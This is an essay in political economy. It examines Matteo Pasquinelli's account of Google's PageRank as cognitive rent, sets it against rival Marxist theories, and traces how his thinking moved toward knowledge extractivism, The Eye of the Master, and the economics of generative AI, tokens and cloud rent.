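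The argument about activity is weaker than it looks. A landlord on a shopping street would also lose income if the shoppers disappeared, but few people would say the shoppers work for the landlord. The case for labour is somewhat stronger with Google, because searchers' clicks improve the ranking, while shoppers do not rebuild the street. Still, Pasquinelli agrees that Google depends on what its users do, and the disagreement is over whether to call it labour. Resale is also compatible with rent, since tenants often sublet buildings.

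Fuchs is more convincing when he points out that these companies keep investing to expand. According to Bilić, Google's parent company employed 27,169 people in research and development in 2016 and spent about $13.9 billion on it, which makes it unlike an absentee landowner. Morozov, in *Critique of Techno-Feudal Reason*, criticises depicting today's capitalists as "mere lazy rentiers", and Norris and Espinosa, in *A Marxian Political Economy of Big Tech and AI*, likewise deny that the large technology companies have departed from ordinary capitalism.

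Google could receive both profit and rent. A farmer who owns his field earns a profit from farming it and also keeps the rent he would otherwise have paid, though the two appear as a single sum in his accounts. Similarly, Google may earn profit on its engineers' work and rent on a position that others cannot reproduce. This explanation fits the evidence better than either Pasquinelli's or Fuchs's.

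### Other answers

Adam Arvidsson and Elanor Colleoni, in *Value in Informational Capitalism and on the Internet* (2012), rejected labour time as a measure of value online. They divided Facebook's 2010 profit of $355 million by its 500 million users and got about 70 cents per user a year. They considered this too little for exploitation to explain what the company was worth. They argued that value comes from the ability to attract and keep people's attachment, and that investors turn it into money through share prices. The 70-cent figure is a poor argument against Fuchs, since taking a small amount from each of many people can still be exploitation. Their point about share prices is better, because a technology company's market value can far exceed what it earns from advertising.

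In *Value, Rent, and the Political Economy of Social Media* (2015), Jakob Rigi and Robert Prey criticised both sides. They denied that users create value by producing digital information, because copying it takes almost no labour. They argued that advertisers pay rent for access to an audience, out of surplus value that workers have produced elsewhere in the economy. Srnicek's *Value, rent and platform capitalism* also rejects the "free labour" thesis in favour of rent.

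Van den Ecker, Reitz and Sevignani (2025), in *The common production of economic advantages*, try to keep the concept of rent while accounting for what users do. They argue that rent in the information economy depends on productive advantages that lie partly beyond any one firm's control. Unlike fertile soil, these advantages come from human social activity. A firm collects rent when it uses a dominant position to capture them. An activity can thus support a rent even if it does not count as labour that produces surplus value. This account comes closest to what Pasquinelli needed. Sevignani had earlier written with Fuchs.

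Applied to the baker's link and the reader's search, the theories give roughly these answers:

| | The link | The search | The oven firm's payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pasquinelli | A judgement that adds network value | Attention that Google can sell | Cognitive rent |
| Fuchs | Unpaid labour | Unpaid labour that produces data | Payment for a commodity, including profit |
| Arvidsson and Colleoni | A sign of reputation | A sign of attachment to Google | A small part of what investors value |
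| Rigi and Prey | No value | No value | Rent, paid from surplus value produced elsewhere |
| van den Ecker and colleagues | Unpaid activity that gives Google an advantage | Unpaid activity that gives Google an advantage | Rent, as far as Google controls the advantage |

### The essay's uptake and the Vienna discussion

Scholars who approve of the essay have tended to combine it with Fuchs's theory. Bilić adopts Pasquinelli's account of capture but says that Google produces two commodities: audiences, which it sells to advertisers, and algorithms, which make money through the company's share price. Both depend on paid and unpaid labour. Deepak P, Steinhoff and Simoes (2024), in *On the Political Economy of Link-based Web Search*, call the essay a "sharp critique" and argue that ranking by links shifted the work of search from paid programmers to unpaid webmasters. They also emphasise that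 links have become commodities. The baker could sell his link to the owner of the oven page, but Google would still pay him nothing.

Pasquinelli defended the theory in Vienna in 2010. He divided the network into hardware, content and metadata (data about other data), and located rent in the friction between these layers. He said activists who campaigned for free content overlooked the companies that controlled the hardware and metadata. The media scholar Elizabeth Van Couvering asked whether the rentier metaphor might help explain what search engines make, since they seem to produce only packaging for other people's material. In reply, Pasquinelli distinguished businesses that sell copyrighted products from those that offer a seemingly free space and build an economy of attention around it. When the computer scientist m.c. schraefel pointed out that Amazon rents servers to people who could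 not afford their own, he replied that he was using "rent" to mean monopolistic exploitation of collective processes.

In answer to a later question, recorded by the Institute of Network Cultures, Pasquinelli said that rent today is more dynamic than feudal rent and that monopolies such as Google's may collapse and give way to others. This is a significant concession, because if a rival can displace Google, part of its income looks like the temporary extra profit of a successful manufacturer rather than rent. Pasquinelli avoids this conclusion by adding that the internet economy has room only for monopolies, so whichever company replaces Google would also collect rent. He gave no argument for this claim in the recorded discussion.

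### "Reclaim your page rank"

A better competitor is no remedy if another monopoly would succeed Google. With the slogan "Reclaim your page rank", Pasquinelli calls instead for people to take back the value they produce. In the essay he rejects two of the ideas he floated in Amsterdam, indexing by volunteers and an open-source ranking. Machines crawl the web continuously, and volunteers working by hand cannot keep up. An open-source ranking would let everyone inspect the formula, but it would still direct attention to the pages with the most valuable links, and whoever ran it would need data centres on Google's scale. Publishing the formula would also help people who want to manipulate it.

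That goal still lacks a method, and Deepak P and colleagues look for one in the design of the web itself. In Xanadu, a hypertext system that Ted Nelson began in 1960, an author who uses someone else's text has to include it by reference, so the original remains visible and receives the attention. The researchers admit that it is unclear how search would work there. They also point to Wikipedia, which allows one page per topic and whose volunteers enforce rules on sources and links. Wikipedia works, but it is only an encyclopedia, and many of its readers arrive through Google.

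Fuchs (2012), in *Google Capitalism*, wants to expropriate Google and turn it into a public, non-profit organisation. He thinks it is a mistake to look for alternatives to Google. The change would keep the technology and end the sale of users' data. But taxpayers or donors would have to replace the advertising income, and a single institution would still decide what people find.

A tax is more modest and easier to carry out. It also suits the theory of rent, because Ricardo argued that a tax on rent falls entirely on the landowner, who is already charging as much as tenants will pay. In 2020 the United Kingdom introduced a 2% tax on the revenue that large search engines earn from British users. Google responded by adding a 2% fee to advertisers' bills for ads shown in the country. Advertisers may have lowered their bids to compensate, in which case Google still bore the cost. Either way,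 the proceeds went to the Treasury and not to the people who make links.

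## From ranking pages to artificial intelligence

Pasquinelli began to move away from the theory of rent in the same Vienna talk in which he defended it. In May, in the abstract for the talk, *Surplus and the Immaterial* (Pasquinelli 2010), he called PageRank "a central diagram of cognitive capitalism and new global rentier". When Pasquinelli (2010) announced a colloquium in Los Angeles for November, he kept the first half of the phrase but replaced the rentier with "the new society of metadata".

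Pasquinelli was responding to a report in *The Economist* that people were producing more digital information than they could store. According to the Institute of Network Cultures, he told the Vienna audience that following trends matters more than storing everything, and that metadata are enough for that. A phone company, for example, can see a group of friends form from its records of who called whom, without recording their conversations. PageRank similarly scores pages without analyzing their text. Pasquinelli contrasted the society of metadata with the "society of control", Deleuze's name for a society that governs people through databases instead of enclosing them in prisons and factories. He also cited the American writer Nicholas Carr, who remarked that people who feed their intelligence into Google make the machine smarter and its founders richer.

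### Valorising information

In *on 'machinic capitalism' and network surplus value*, Pasquinelli (2011) told the mailing list nettime that his next essay was an attempt to connect Marxism with the theory of computers. The essay relies on Romano Alquati, a workerist sociologist who studied the Olivetti factory in Ivrea in the early 1960s. Olivetti made typewriters and calculators, and in 1959 it launched an early transistor computer. Alquati interviewed the workers and drew them into the research. *The Labour of Information* (Pasquinelli 2023) explains the distinction Alquati arrived at between "control information" and "valorising information".

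Suppose a worker is shaping a typewriter part on a lathe and hears that the tool is cutting too deep. She slows the lathe and shifts the part slightly. Alquati calls such small decisions valorising information, and for him they are what matters most in her work because they give the part its useful form. The factory also records her speed and her rejected parts, and managers use these figures as control information to check whether production is on plan. They can then make her new speed the standard, or have engineers build it into the next lathe, so that the machine sets the speed and the next worker has to follow it.

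It is unclear whether Alquati thought anyone could measure this contribution. In *The Labour of Information* he defines productive labour by the "quality" of the information a worker passes on, but in the Portuguese translation of the 2011 essay, *Capitalismo maquínico e mais-valia de rede*, the word is "quantity". Computing value from data requires the definition based on quantity.

Pasquinelli applies the scheme to the internet, where a link or a click replaces the worker's adjustment and metadata replace the managers' figures. He says companies and governments use metadata to measure the value of social relations, improve their machines, and monitor and predict what large numbers of people do. PageRank is his example of both measurement and improvement. In the English version, *Italian Operaismo and the Information Machine*, he writes that information machines measure value by the number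 of links per node. This is not quite accurate for PageRank, which does not simply count links per node, a method Katz had objected to as a popularity contest.

In 2009 Pasquinelli listed "dataveillance" among the worries that distracted critics from the economics of Google, but in this essay he counts it among the main uses of metadata. Of those uses, improving machines matters most for his later work. In his 2009 account, Google collected people's judgements and charged for access to the result. In his 2011 account, the judgements also change the machine, as they did at Olivetti. The later account fits a system that learns from clicks much better than it fits the 1998 formula, in which new links change the scores but not the calculation.

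The analogy explains how knowledge gets into a machine, but it does not show that the people who supply that knowledge are workers. Alquati's lathe operators were paid a wage and had a foreman who could order them to work at the new speed.

By 2014 PageRank was no longer central to Pasquinelli's work. *The Eye of the Algorithm* (Pasquinelli, 2014) describes cognitive capitalism as a "mega-machine" that includes search engines, warehouses, intelligence agencies and climate research, but mentions neither PageRank nor rent. Google appears mainly through Flu Trends, a service that estimated the spread of influenza from people's searches, which Pasquinelli takes as a sign of Google's power to govern by algorithm. The example was a poor choice, because David Lazer and colleagues had reported in *Science* that March that Flu Trends had overestimated flu in 100 of 108 weeks. Pasquinelli's later book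 develops the essay's claim that artificial intelligence, like any machine, "comes to replace a set of social relations". In *Code Surplus Value and the Augmented Intellect*, his notes for a conference that year, he asked how the production of value is related to its extraction once machines contain collective knowledge.

### Knowledge extractivism

In *The Nooscope manifested*, Pasquinelli and Vladan Joler (2020), a Serbian researcher and artist known for diagrams of technical systems, mapped machine learning as an assembly line that runs from data through an algorithm to a model. They wanted to present AI as an instrument for seeing patterns, like a microscope, rather than as a mind. Their term "knowledge extractivism" describes an economy in which companies take knowledge from people and use it in such instruments.

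The process starts with people doing something that leaves a trace. Suppose bakers photograph four loaves. Someone collects the photographs and converts each into a number, the average brightness of the loaf, which gives 20, 30, 60 and 70. Someone else labels the first two "rye" and the others "wheat". Companies often hire people on platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk to do this labelling for a few cents an item. ImageNet, the collection of more than fourteen million pictures behind the rise of deep learning, depended on these workers.

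The learning algorithm now searches for a rule that reproduces the labels. It might first class every loaf darker than 25 as rye, which mislabels the loaf at 30, and then raise the limit until the errors stop, say at 45. The number 45 is the model. A real model has billions of such numbers, also set by repeated correction. The loaf model's owner can delete the photographs, dismiss the labellers and sell loaf sorting as a service. If a baker then invents a very dark wheat loaf, the model labels it rye. Pasquinelli and Joler call this fault the "undetection of the new".

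A company that trains a model takes more from the baker than Google did with PageRank. Google needed his link and left his page where it was, whereas training uses the page's content. The word "extractivism" only partly fits this. Mining removes the ore, but the baker still has his photographs and still knows how to bake, though he may lose customers.

### From the general intellect to the collective worker

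Between the earlier essays and the map, Pasquinelli changed his mind about Marx. *On the origins of Marx's general intellect* (Pasquinelli 2019) traces the phrase to the Irish socialist William Thompson, who wrote in 1824 that knowledge could become "an instrument, capable of being detached from labour and opposed to it". Thompson also noticed that knowledge, unlike other wealth, multiplies as it spreads.

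In the *Grundrisse*, Marx speculated that the growth of knowledge would make labour time a useless measure of wealth and bring capitalism down. Post-operaismo took its optimism from these pages. Pasquinelli points out that Marx had abandoned the idea by the time he published *Capital*, where the "collective worker", all the people who cooperate in a workplace, replaces the general intellect. In this later account, knowledge in machines strengthens capital by raising what Marx called relative surplus value. If machines make food and clothing so cheap that a worker produces the equivalent of the wage in four hours instead of five, the employer gains an hour from the same working day.

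This undercuts the 2009 essay's idea of a common intellect that people produce outside any firm. Pasquinelli now warns against separating collective knowledge from the machines and measuring instruments that embody it. A landlord can collect rent without knowing how his tenants work, but the owner of a machine that imitates them needs to know. Pasquinelli never says that he has given up the theory of rent, though he now uses it to explain less.

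### *The Eye of the Master*

Pasquinelli (2023) argues in *The Eye of the Master* that AI imitates the way people organise their work and their relations with one another, not the biological brain. He bases this thesis on what he calls the labour theory of automation, which he takes from Charles Babbage, the English mathematician who designed mechanical computers in the nineteenth century. Babbage observed that once a workshop has divided a job into simple steps, someone can build a machine to carry them out.

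Babbage's own Difference Engine is the best evidence. In the 1790s the French engineer Gaspard de Prony had to produce enormous mathematical tables, and he divided the work so that most of his staff only added and subtracted. Square numbers illustrate the method. The squares 1, 4, 9 and 16 differ by 3, 5 and 7, and these differences always grow by 2. The next difference is 9, so the next square can be found without multiplying, as 16 + 9 = 25. Babbage realised that if people who could only add were able to make the tables, so could a machine that could only add.

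Babbage also saw that dividing a job lets an employer work out what each part should cost. If a ten-hour job includes two hours of skilled work, a skilled worker paid five shillings an hour costs 50 shillings to do all of it. If an assistant paid one shilling an hour does the other eight hours, the cost falls to 18 shillings. Pasquinelli concludes that dividing labour also measures and ranks people, and that this ranking carries over to machines.

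The evidence is thinner for neural networks, the technique behind today's AI. Pasquinelli prepared this part of the argument in an article about the economist Friedrich Hayek, which his website lists as *How to Make a Class* (2021). Hayek held that prices coordinate the knowledge scattered among buyers and sellers, which no planner could gather. In *The Sensory Order* (1952), he described the brain in a similar way, as a network that sorts sensations through its connections. Frank Rosenblatt, the American psychologist who invented the perceptron, an early neural network, cited *The Sensory Order* in 1958. In the concluding chapter of his own book, published separately as *The Automation of General Intelligence* (Pasquinelli 2023), Pasquinelli adds that Rosenblatt borrowed mathematics from psychometrics, the statistical measurement of mental abilities. He infers that machine learning automates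 the tools psychologists had used to rank people.

This shows that ideas about society influenced Rosenblatt, but not that the perceptron copied a division of labour, as the Difference Engine did. No team of clerks had been recognising shapes in the way the perceptron did. Shared mathematics also proves little. Machine learning also uses the method of least squares, which Legendre published in 1805 for calculating the orbits of comets, but this does not mean that machine learning automates astronomy.

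In *Beyond the Schism of Value Form and Labor Form in AI Studies*, a reply to a hostile review by the literary scholar Marc Kohlbry, Pasquinelli criticised scholars who infer that one thing produced another because the two have the same structure. He thought such analogies could start an inquiry but could not support a thesis. But a year later he wrote of a "structural isomorphism between labour, automation, and commodity form" and called all knowledge a division of labour in a broad sense. If that is true, nothing an AI system could do would count against the theory.

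Kohlbry (2024), in *Marc Kohlbry reviews The Eye of the Master*, complained that the book does little to bring out the voices of the people these technologies impoverish. Pasquinelli answered that the theory credits ordinary workers with inventing the logic of machines. Hall, in *30-Second Book Review No.3*, objects that a nineteenth-century theory settles the politics of AI before anyone has looked at it.

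### Did the essay anticipate the book?

PageRank appears in one sentence of the book's conclusion. Pasquinelli writes that its launch in 1998 is conventionally regarded as the first large-scale processing of "big data" from digital networks, and he cites the 2009 essay in a note. He then turns to Facebook's map of friendships, the analysis of movements that the US military uses to pick drone targets, and the tracking of delivery riders. In this account, PageRank has become an early case of measuring collective behaviour. Pasquinelli repeatedly mentions monopoly in the conclusion but never uses the word "rent".

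| | 2009 essay | 2023 book |
|---|---|---|
| What companies take | Links, as judgements of pages | Skills, ways of cooperating, culture and data on behaviour |
| Technique | A formula that scores pages | Statistical models that imitate what people do |
| Form of the gain | Cognitive rent | Monopoly, together with cheaper and more controllable labour |
| Remedy | People reclaim the value of their links | People change wages, property and the organisation of work, then build other machines |

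Pasquinelli said in 2009 that people produce something valuable together without pay, that a private algorithm captures it, and that the company behind the algorithm needs no copyright in their work. All three claims still hold for AI companies that train models on the web. By then he was already treating an algorithm as a diagram of social relations.

Any other link to artificial intelligence comes from reading Pasquinelli's later work back into the essay. The essay is about ranking pages that people have written, and its argument doesn't cover machines that write pages themselves. Babbage's principles and the automation of mental work belong to the later texts. The turning point is the 2011 essay, where Pasquinelli used Alquati's work to explain how people's decisions end up inside a machine. Carr's remark about making Google smarter is closer to the AI argument than anything in Pasquinelli's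 own theory of rent.

The remedies differ more than the diagnoses. The PageRank essay's call to reclaim the value of a link assumes that the link has a value somebody could pay back. In 2023 Pasquinelli thinks the first step has to be political, and he is sceptical of calls to redesign AI while the monopolies remain. He mentions proposals to turn the large platforms into public services or to build public alternatives. He also recommends taking AI apart "dataset by dataset" and gives practical examples, such as Turkopticon, Lilly Irani's project to make the workers of Amazon Mechanical Turk visible. This is more concrete than "Reclaim your page rank", but it leaves open who would pay for the data centres.

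### When the machine answers

Pasquinelli calls large models trained on text, images and other data "the closest approximation of the mechanization of the 'general intellect'" so far. They can also answer questions directly, which PageRank could not. If a reader asks Google how long rye dough should rise, a ranking sends her to the retired baker's page, where he may sell her a book or earn a little from an advertisement. A chatbot trained on his page and a thousand others can answer her without sending her there.

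The Pew Research Center measured part of this effect by following the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. When Google put an AI summary at the top of the results, people clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits and on a link inside the summary in only 1%. Without a summary, they clicked on an ordinary result in 15% of visits. The summaries may not have caused the whole difference, because Google may show them mostly for questions that need no further reading.

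Google's old business depended on pages like the baker's and had to send him visitors, because searchers came to Google to reach those pages. A model is trained on his page and can keep answering after he has taken it down. Its owner therefore has a stock of past activity in a machine, whereas the rentier lived off activity that was still going on around him. This makes the model's owner more like Marx's factory owner than a landlord, which supports Pasquinelli's change of theory.

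The contrast is only partial, since Google was already showing short answers copied from web pages in the 2010s, and many chatbots search the web and link to what they find. Models also need new text to cover new things. If bakers stop publishing because nobody visits their sites, the models' information about bread will slowly go out of date.

### Tokens and rent

Pasquinelli (2025) discussed generative AI directly in *Vectors for Workers*, the lecture he gave in London on 7 November 2025 when he received the Deutscher Memorial Prize for the book. He called the release of ChatGPT the symbolic end of the "knowledge society", the belief that spreading knowledge would bring general prosperity. He said its supporters had underestimated how easily machines could take over knowledge work.

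Pasquinelli builds his economic argument on tokens, the fragments of words into which a language model divides text. AI companies commonly charge by the token for what a user types and what the model writes. In the written version of March 2026, he says that workers already have to buy tokens to do their jobs, and so pay for the automation of part of their own work. A translator who uses a chatbot for her first drafts is one example. Carpenters have always bought saws, so her case differs from theirs only if the tool contains the earlier work of translators like her, and if she cannot refuse to buy it because clients now expect the lower price.

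Pasquinelli describes AI as tending towards monopoly because its purpose is to capture all cooperative labour and collective knowledge. He calls its economic form "eigencapital", with tokens as the units of measurement and vectors, or lists of numbers, as the units of calculation. The name presumably comes from the eigenvectors of linear algebra. PageRank's scores form an eigenvector, so applying the formula to the finished list of scores gives the same list back.

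The idea of rent survives in the passage from McKenzie Wark that opens Pasquinelli's lecture. Wark compares information to land and argues that a "vectoralist" class has turned what was once collective property into its own. The economist Yanis Varoufakis goes further in *Technofeudalism* (2023). He calls the fees that sellers pay to platforms "cloud rent" and argues that users build the platforms' algorithms by training them without pay. His main examples are online shops and voice assistants, but a chatbot that learns from its users and charges a subscription would also fit.

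Whether such income is rent depends on whether competitors can reproduce what earns it. Much of the text that models learn from is on the public web, and several companies have trained rival models on it, so owning a model does not give a company a monopoly of the common intellect. Pasquinelli points instead to the cloud infrastructure of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. But any company with enough money can build data centres, so the income from them is ordinary profit on Sasaki's definition. This supports Norris and Espinosa's view that the business of the large technology companies is not a break with capitalism. The case for rent is stronger where a company has exclusive records of use or a default place on phones, as Google does in search.

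AI companies now pay some rent to the owners of text. In 2024 News Corp, the publisher of the *Wall Street Journal*, licensed its articles to OpenAI. News Corp is the landlord in this deal, and it can charge because it holds the copyright, which Pasquinelli's rentier could do without. The baker could ask for a fee too, but an AI company has little reason to negotiate over one page about bread.
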